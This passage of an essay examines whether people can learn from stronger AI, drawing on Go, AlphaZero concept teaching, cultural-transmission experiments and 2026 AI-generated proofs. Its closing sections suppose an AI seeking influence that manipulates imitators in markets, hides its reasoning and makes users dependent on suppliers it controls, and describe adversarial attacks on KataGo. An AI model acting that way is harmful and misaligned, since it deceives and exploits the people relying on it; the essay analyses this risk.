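Shin and his co-authors found several signs that players had learned more than the programs' moves, though memorising those could explain some of the improvement. The roughly 60% of professionals' moves that didn't match KataGo's choice also improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet moves up to the 50th got better. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. They therefore seem to have learned something about how the programs judge positions, which is part of the method. The study can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but the quality of play had barely changed in the previous 66 years, so it is hard to think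 of another cause.

Professionals are still far weaker than the programs. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, even though he started with a two-stone advantage. In chess, the best human player has a rating of about 2,840, while the strongest programs have ratings of around 3,600. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the programs mostly play each other. If they were, the usual formula would give the human's expected share of the points as

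expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating and a draw counts as half a point. With a difference of 760, the human scores 1.2%. A human who gained 100 rating points, an enormous improvement at that level, would score 2.2%. People can learn a great deal from a superior opponent and still lose nearly every game.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Someone who studies a program's games has to guess why it chose its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the reasons inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

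AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score, with as many weights as possible equal to zero.

This produced many candidate concepts. The researchers kept a concept only if teaching it to another AI program helped that program choose better moves, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining concept, they made puzzles from positions in which it mattered. In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side.

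Four of the world's top grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then attempted more. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested they understood the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the usual principles of good play. Schut and colleagues suspect that experts rule out some ideas too early because they have learned which ones normally matter in a given kind of position.

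Four people are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, the researchers had discarded those that another program couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not how much. It also required access to AlphaZero's internal calculations, which a follower has only if it controls the leader's computers or has a copy of its files.

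### Whether the lesson lasts

A strategy that people learn from a machine has a lasting effect only if they can pass it on. In 2022, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with chains of players. Each player saw the previous player's route through a network in which every step won or lost points, then chose their own. People tend to avoid a large loss even when it leads to larger gains later. In some chains, an algorithm with a different bias replaced one player. The next person did better as a result, but the benefit soon disappeared further down the chain. The researchers suggested that this happened because human bias led people back to the kind of route they would have chosen anyway.

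A later, preregistered experiment had a better outcome. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that groups of people could understand a machine's strategy and keep passing it on. According to the paper, the change lasts only if people are unlikely to find the strategy by themselves, they can learn it, and it clearly works better than what they already do.

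Some Go openings may have failed the last condition. Shin and colleagues noticed that the first ten moves of professional games improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse. They speculate that players had found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were, which players can now check with a program.

Copying a long-term plan for gaining influence would be more like the 1980s. If a plan costs money for five years and pays off in the sixth, people may abandon it in the third, much as the players avoided routes with a large loss. They would have more reason to persist if they saw the AI succeeding with the same plan, but by then they would be several years late.

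### Proofs that people could read

In mathematics, a follower can check a result without waiting years. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems, fewer than 10% of the problems it had given its AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet. AI produced several more famous proofs over the following weeks, and people understood some much faster than others.

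| Result | Release of the AI proof | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| Unique games conjecture | 6 October | An expert on the problem had given a talk about the proof by 30 October |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Experts had worked through the proof by 19 October |
| Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis | 26 October | Two researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October |
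| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | Four researchers had written an explanation by 8 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Two organisations confirmed the proof the next day, but no readable explanation had appeared by 28 November |

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis stated that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps to solve a formula with *n* variables. OpenAI's method needs roughly

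2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is another constant. As *n* grows, this exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

Lance Fortnow describes what happened next in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity and gave up the best possible running time. Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out that the result also gives a faster way to simulate certain theoretical computers. Within days, therefore, people had understood the method well enough to rework it and draw a new conclusion from it.

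The explanations kept getting easier to follow. Less than four weeks after the release, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). A week later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page proof that didn't rely on other papers.

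People also understood the quasi-Riemann proof quickly, probably because they already knew most of what was in it. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and has most of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI found connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had expected a proof to take new ones. It used techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered, and both were among the experts who worked through the proof. The followers had high absorptive capacity because they had helped create what the leader was using.

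The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an unreleased version of Claude. Aaronson posed the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009, but he says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that other experts had already gone over the proof and understood it, while he had not. He had known about the proof for several weeks before the announcement, and the experts who explained it may have had a similar head start, so it probably took people longer than two days to understand it.

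### How much the readers relied on AI

Many of these readers had help from AI. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas in their proof were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively. They called it "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches and for turning sketches into formal arguments.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the unique games conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's proof of it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. Her messages appear in an October post by her husband (Aaronson, 2026). She asked OpenAI's Astra model what a key component of the proof was for, and it pieced together the answer from statements scattered across the paper. She gave a talk less than four weeks after the release.

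No one has measured how long the same experts would have taken without AI, and there are other reasons for their speed. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so readers of those proofs could spend their time on why the argument worked instead of looking for mistakes. O'Donnell and Kintali also made their task easier by accepting a weaker result. The leader, OpenAI, also wanted people to understand its refutation. According to Fortnow, it arranged for three leading experts to verify and study it.

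AI help probably mattered most where the writing was worst. Moshkovitz's account suggests that she would have been stuck without AI help, while the experts on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis were reading about techniques they knew well. This evidence is mostly about people with AI assistants, so it gives little reason to think that unaided people could have kept up.

### Checked but not understood

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof only in Lean. It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code humans had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The organisation behind Lean and another group confirmed the proof the next day.

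Almost nobody can read the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge thinks most of those pages are unnecessary, but he had not published an explanation. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

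A person can check every line of a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 1985 his doctoral adviser asked him to read a difficult manuscript. After many hours he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof of it.

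The same could happen on a larger scale with the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can already build on the theorem because they need only know that it is true, but they can't yet use its method on another problem. With the exponential time hypothesis, people have the result and much of the method.

None of these cases shows people gaining the ability to keep producing such results. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI could hardly have written its proof by studying Anthropic's for a few hours. The two companies had AI of similar ability working on the same problem, which is the situation Christiano had in mind when he replied to Wei Dai. Human experts had been trying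 to solve the problem for decades without success.

The mathematicians have had only weeks to learn, and becoming an expert usually takes years. Some of the new techniques may eventually help people prove theorems they couldn't have proved before, just as Go players now make better moves in positions nobody has seen. But after ten years, Go players still can't match the programs they learned from, and those programs were changing far more slowly than the mathematical AI of 2026.

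### A leader that reacts

A Go program doesn't change its play to thwart people who copy it, and a theorem stays true no matter how many people use it. But a strategy for gaining influence can stop working once others adopt it, and a leader that knows it has imitators can take advantage of them.

In chess, if Black copies each of White's moves in mirror image, White can win Black's queen on the sixth move. The copied moves are good, but Black makes each one a turn too late. Taylor's symmetry proof doesn't have this problem because the human groups in it act at the same time as the AI and already know its policy. People who have to watch an AI before they can copy it act too late, as Black does.

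The same thing could happen in a market. Suppose an AI notices that investors buy whatever it buys. It can buy shares in a mediocre company, wait for its imitators to push up the price, and sell to them. If they stop copying it, they also miss its good investments. To protect themselves, they would need to know its method well enough to work out why it chose each company.

An AI also has no need to explain its reasons. A Lean proof must contain every step for the checker to accept it, so even the Riemann proof gives mathematicians something to study. But a business deal or a political alliance can succeed without anyone else knowing what it is for. OpenAI's papers were hard to read even though the company wanted experts to study them, so an AI that wanted to be hard to understand could presumably make its work much harder to follow.

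People cannot check a plan the way Lean checks a proof, because whether the plan works depends on how others respond, including the AI that people are copying. A plan can also do harm that nobody notices until later, for instance by making its users dependent on a supplier that the AI controls.

Speed makes all of these problems worse. If 20 teams of experts each needed a month to understand one result, they would take about a year and a half to get through the 372 problems that OpenAI's October manuscripts solved, and new results kept arriving. Aaronson wrote in November that he wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest them all. Mathematicians lose nothing by leaving a theorem for later, but in a contest for resources, the AI could act on each new strategy while people were still studying the first.

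People don't always have to match a stronger opponent to beat it, though. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into a mistake that human players would easily spot. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a leading program based on KataGo, without computer help during the games. Copying a machine's method let him beat a far stronger player, though he was still no better than it at ordinary Go.

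KataGo's developers then trained it to resist the attack, and other researchers found new attacks that still worked. But the attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of KataGo, which couldn't refuse to play or change its strategy between games. An AI competing for influence could do both, and people might get only one chance to exploit a weakness before the AI fixed it.
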